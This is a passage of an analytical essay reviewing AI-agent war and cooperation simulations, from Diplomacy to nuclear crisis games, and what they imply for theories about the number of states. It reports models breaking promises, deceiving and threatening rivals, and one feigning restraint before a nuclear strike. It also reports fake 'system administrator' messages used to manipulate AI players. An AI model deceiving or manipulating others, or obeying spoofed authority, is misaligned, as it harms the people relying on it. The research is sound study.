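Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom ran one model with one kind of instruction and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 generations of copying. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

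| | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common fund** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Disaster prevention** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups did much worse in all three games, but fear of the other players may not be the reason. In the common fund game, a player who pays in 1 gets back 2/n of it, where n is the group size, and so loses 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Players in larger groups therefore have more reason to hold back. Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the corresponding payoffs constant in their experiment with people.

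Copying is also less likely to spread cooperation in large groups. If half the users cooperate, one in 16 random groups of four contains only cooperators, and its high earnings attract imitators. A random group of 64 almost never contains only cooperators.

The models wrote their strategies only once, and Willis and colleagues drew on the same collection for both group sizes. The experiment therefore shows which strategies spread when people copy the successful ones. It gives little evidence about whether an AI player becomes more suspicious when it has more rivals.

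*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran two tasks at several group sizes and found that extra players helped in one way and hurt in another. In the first task, each AI agent can make one shape cheaply but has orders for other shapes, so it has to trade. In the second, investors choose between a private account and a group pool, which earns more in total but splits the returns equally. Some agents had only a short description of their role, and others also had instructions based on theories of teamwork.

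With the plain instructions, all four models earned more on average with ten traders than with four, probably because each trader had more possible partners. GPT-5.5's average rose from 335 to 395. But the share of agents that filled all their orders fell from 33% to 10% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude, and none of the other two models' agents filled all their orders at either size.

The larger groups of investors cooperated less. The table shows the share of investments that went to the group pool when agents had the teamwork instructions.

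| | 3 investors | 6 investors | 9 investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4** | 83% | 15% | 13% |
| **Qwen 3.6** | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 83% | 84% | 64% |

Claude's agents still ended up with almost three times as much money each in the group of nine as in the group of three, so less cooperation did not always mean smaller gains. Talking did not always help either. In one failed game, the agents used their messages to confirm that they all preferred the private account.

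These numbers are weak evidence, because each figure for the groups of eight and ten traders seems to come from a single game. The share who filled all their orders changes in steps of one agent (10% is one agent in ten). Still, the two tasks resemble the two sides of the argument about pairs of states. Deutsch and Singer expect more states to bring more partners, as in the trading task, while Mearsheimer expects them to bring more opportunities for conflict. Which effect is larger may depend on the players' goals.

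The third study comes closest to international politics. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then move their armies and fleets at the same time. A power wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided the seven powers among two to five AI agents. They concluded that the models played worse as the number of agents grew, with fewer successful attacks and smaller gains.

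However, the tested model controlled three powers when there were two agents, and only one when there were four or five. The table compares what OpenAI's o1 held at the start and end of the games without negotiation.

| Agents | Powers that o1 controlled | Centres at the start | Centres at the end | End divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 7 | 20 | 2.9 |
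| 4 | Russia | 4 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 5 | Germany | 3 | 15 | 5.0 |

o1 did better relative to where it started when there were more agents. Attacks rose from 19% of its moves with two agents to 40% with four. The share also roughly doubled for the two older OpenAI models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. When players could negotiate, the increase disappeared for o1 but not for the other two.

The design offers a simpler explanation for that result than each player becoming more aggressive when there are more of them. An agent that runs Russia and Turkey has no reason to send one against the other, so it has fewer neighbours to attack than an agent that runs Russia alone. The opponents also changed from one setting to the next, and Yao and colleagues played each setting only once with negotiation and once without. Diplomacy also cannot show whether more players make war more likely to break out, because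 a power can win only by conquest.

Their tests with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, better isolate the effect of the number of players. Two to five copies of the same model played together. Even in this simple setting, adding players had no consistent effect. Of the nine models, five scored higher with five players than with two, and four scored lower. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 6 to 13 out of 25, while o1's fell from 16.4 to 14.2.

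### Simulated crises with a fixed number of states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran one of the best-known early war simulations with AI players. Eight copies of the same model each led a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios.

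All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear decline in escalation by the end. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. It also launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per game, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. These models date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

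Rivera and colleagues chose eight nations because that allowed a wide range of national profiles without costing too much, and never varied the number. They reported scores per nation so that the results would not depend on the number of nations. Dividing by eight makes totals comparable, but a nation's behaviour may still depend on how many others it faces. The averages also don't show how many of the games had a war, since twelve nuclear strikes in ten games could all have come from one game or been spread across all ten.

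Seven AI players can also play Diplomacy, each controlling one power. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested models as France against six copies of a smaller model. In eight games each, four of the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They kept promises to stay neutral much more often than promises to support another power's units. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, broke 10% of its neutrality promises and 66% of its support promises.

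In these games, all four models broke most of their promises of support. This matters for the argument about coalitions, because a coalition against a conqueror needs states that will send help. But the figures probably overstate deliberate betrayal, because an AI judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models often wrote invalid support orders, which the game rejected.

Duffy and colleagues also found that as most models gained territory, they came to rate the other powers as enemies. This resembles the encirclement that Mearsheimer says potential hegemons feel. But the ratings do not show that the other powers actually combined against the leader.

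Friendly relations may have restrained one of the strongest players. OpenAI's o3 outscored another model, Kimi K2, by 3.1 points when players could not negotiate, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that negotiation made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. Deutsch and Singer would expect such restraint, but the comparison involves only two models, and negotiation could have narrowed the gap in other ways.

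*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and only two players, who led rival nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, mostly against each other. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

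Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most peaceful option they chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

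GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits Chupilkin's finding that players who know when the game will end are more likely to fight. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular crises, so other features of those crises may explain some of the difference.

The games also show that two players are enough for serious miscalculation. In one, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear strike on the next turn. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. Waltz expects two powers to overreact and several powers to miscalculate, but Payne's players did both in two-player games. There was no three-player version, so we can't tell whether a third power would have made either problem better or worse.

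### Why an eight-player study and a two-player study cannot be compared

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in Rivera's eight-nation simulations, while all three of Payne's models used them in most of their two-nation games. This difference isn't good evidence that more states make nuclear war less likely, because the studies also differ in almost everything else.

| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
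|---|---|---|
| **Players** | Eight | Two |
| **Models** | From 2023 | From 2025 |
| **Who plays whom** | Copies of one model | Mostly different models |
| **Starting point** | No conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack | A crisis between nuclear superpowers |
| **Length** | 14 turns | Up to 40 turns |
| **Accidents** | None | Occasional, always towards escalation |
| **Main measure** | Average escalation per nation | Most severe action by each player |

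Any of these differences could explain why Payne's players used nuclear weapons more. A player that starts in a nuclear crisis has more reason to consider a nuclear strike than one that starts at peace.

Even if two studies used identical models and rules, their results would still depend on what they measured. A game with more nations is more likely to include at least one nuclear strike, even if no nation is more willing to launch one. A study that counts games with a strike can therefore seem to disagree with one that averages over nations, even when the players behave identically.

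A better test would be to run the same simulation with two, three, five and eight nations and record every attacker. Rivera and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could do this. They would have to choose between removing nations, which leaves the others with fewer targets and possible allies, and merging them, which creates larger and stronger states, as in the Diplomacy experiment. If the attack rate changed in the same direction under both methods, the number of states would be a much more convincing explanation.

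### Comparisons with human players

A test of this kind would still measure how AI models behave, which may differ from how people do. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. The last result is especially a problem for research on polarity, because most theories of balancing assume that states can tell a dangerous rival from a harmless one.

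*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students who had played four crisis simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

Each decision offered three to six options, so a player choosing at random would agree with the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The best models clearly exceeded this range in the first round, but in the second even the best only reached the top of it. This doesn't necessarily mean they chose badly, because there appears to have been only one human choice for each decision, and a second group of students might have disagreed with the first almost as often as the models did.

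The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. The students learned the results of the first round and discussed them before choosing again. The models had to choose for every country in both rounds in response to a single prompt, so they could not react to the first round's results. This alone could account for much of the fall in agreement. Because one model chose for every country, the test also removed the uncertainty about other players that arguments over polarity depend on.

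In Solopova and colleagues' study, the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and lower risk, whereas Payne's models often threatened and deceived each other. The two studies used different models and also gave them different roles. Solopova and colleagues told theirs to act as an analyst at a think tank, while Payne made his national leaders with a rival to beat. Neither study is a good basis for concluding that AI models are naturally peaceful or warlike.

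### Small changes to the instructions

Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt can change how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's eight-nation game with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they asked each nation to write down how it would balance its goals against the risk of provoking others, the average escalation score fell by 28%. When they asked each nation to write about ways to de-escalate, the score fell by 57% and nuclear strikes disappeared.

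Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and lowering it from 1 to almost 0 also cut escalation, by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of such models in national security are premature, since users can manage the problem easily.

Their experiment shows that users of this model can reduce escalation. But it tested only one model, with ten games for each change, and the nations still escalated over the 14 days, though less. Instructions can also have the opposite effect. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in the Diplomacy experiments to encourage attack, the share of one small model's orders that kept units in place fell from 59% to 24%.

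The language a model reasons in can matter as much as the instructions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a rival that could not retaliate. A nuclear attack guaranteed victory. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch when prompted in English and in Japanese.

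| The country's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Losing badly** | 97% | 90% |
| **Level with its rival** | 93% | 17% |
| **Winning easily** | 40% | 0% |

Touchent also ran the last case with an explicit instruction about which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched 40% of the time without the instruction, 37% when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. Telling it to write its analysis in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, even though the prompt was already in English. Five of the other models launched in most cases in every language.

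These effects are larger than the 16-point rise in the war rate that Chupilkin found when a third player was added. For example, a sentence about the language of reasoning could change a launch rate by more than 50 points. This sensitivity to wording makes the size of Chupilkin's effect hard to generalise, but it does not invalidate a comparison in which only the number of players changes, since both versions use nearly the same wording.

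An extra player can raise the war rate without changing anyone's behaviour, and the size of the increase depends on how aggressive the prompt makes the players. If each player attacks independently with a probability of 50%, a third player raises the war rate by 12.5 percentage points. If a more cautious prompt lowers that probability to 10%, a third player raises it by about 8 points. Researchers who want to generalise should therefore repeat the comparison under several prompts.

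Human leaders also respond to how advisers present a choice, so some sensitivity to wording is realistic. Other weaknesses are specific to AI models. In one of Duffy's experiments, Turkey tried to win over six powers that regarded it as an enemy. Ordinary lies worked in 11% of attempts, while messages posing as compulsory commands from the system administrator worked in 31%. A real foreign ministry would not abandon a war because of such a message from an enemy. All six powers ran on the same small model, and other models may resist better.

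### Whether models repeat theories they have read

Language models learn from text that probably includes much of the literature on war that researchers want to test. Rivera and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the escalation they saw, though they say the hypothesis needs testing. Scholars of international relations have written more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, so a model trained on their work may lean towards escalation.

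If the hypothesis is right, some apparent confirmations of theory are circular. Payne reports that the AI players' behaviour supports Jervis's work on misperception and other classic ideas about commitment and escalation. But a model trained on Jervis's work may reproduce his theory because the scenario resembles the situations he describes. In one game Claude justified a nuclear threat by writing, "As the declining hegemon, accepting their territorial gains would trigger cascade effects globally." That sentence could come from an article on power transition theory, though the scenario was about a power transition, so the prompt may also have supplied some of the vocabulary.

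Chupilkin's game raises the same problem. Many textbooks cover the Prisoner's Dilemma and backward induction, so a model that attacks because the last round is known may be repeating a familiar solution. This objection applies a little less to the change from two players to three, because textbooks are less consistent about what should happen when a third player is added.

Some evidence suggests that the text a model was trained on is only part of the explanation. When Elbaum and Panter added a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt, the average score fell by only 8%, far less than when they asked the model to think about de-escalation. This is a weak test, because a 50-word summary can't undo what a model learned in training. In Rivera's experiment, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm launched about 20 nuclear strikes per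 game in the scenario without an initial conflict, while the standard version launched none. The two versions had presumably learned from much the same text, so later training must matter a great deal as well.

The players in Payne's games refused to make concessions, which is also hard to explain if they were just reciting theory. In bargaining models such as Powell's, a state that expects to do badly in a war gives something up to avoid it. Payne suggests that training may have taught the players to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. In either case, they didn't follow a large body of writing in which concessions are often rational.

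Researchers could test whether an AI player is reasoning or imitating what it has read by changing the game's setting but keeping its payoffs. If the game is about shipping companies instead of states, a player that works out its own interests should behave in the same way, while one that is imitating books about war should become less aggressive. Another test would use payoffs that make following the familiar theory a bad choice.

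Real leaders have read theories too, and some have acted on them, so a model that repeats what it has read might predict a government's behaviour quite well. But the model's agreement with a theory would not be independent evidence for that theory, because the theory would have helped to produce the behaviour.

### What these experiments are good for

Defenders of such experiments can reply that they are useful even if AI players do not resemble states. A theory of war claims that certain conditions lead to certain choices, and researchers can create those conditions in an experiment and see whether the choices follow. In Chupilkin's game, more possible attackers led to more war. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often real states are in the same position.

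Simulations can also suggest questions for historians. If AI players keep promises of neutrality much more often than promises of military support, historians could check the records of past alliances to see whether states have done the same. The evidence would come from those records, so the simulation would not need to be realistic. Historians could similarly test whether crises with a fixed deadline, such as an ultimatum's, have escalated more often than open-ended ones.

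These experiments are direct evidence about situations where AI agents themselves make the decisions. Willis and colleagues give the example of automated programs that collect training data for AI models. So many of them visited some small code-hosting websites at once that the sites stopped working. The finding that large groups of AI agents can drift towards selfish strategies applies fairly directly to these programs, whether or not they resemble states.

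Military and diplomatic use is an intermediate case. Elbaum and Panter report that American national security agencies already use language models, and expect officials to rely on them for planning and suggesting courses of action. A human would normally still make the final decision, a step most of the simulations leave out. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials may come to accept a model's advice with little thought. If so, the behaviour of unsupervised models would be a better guide to how states would act than it seems.

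If several governments used AI advisers in the same crisis, the advisers would probably be different models with different instructions, so experiments in which every player is a copy of the same model could be misleading. In Payne's games, Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline, so the result depended on the combination of opponent and situation. Tests would therefore have to use the combinations of models that governments adopt, and researchers would have to repeat them whenever a government changed its model or instructions.
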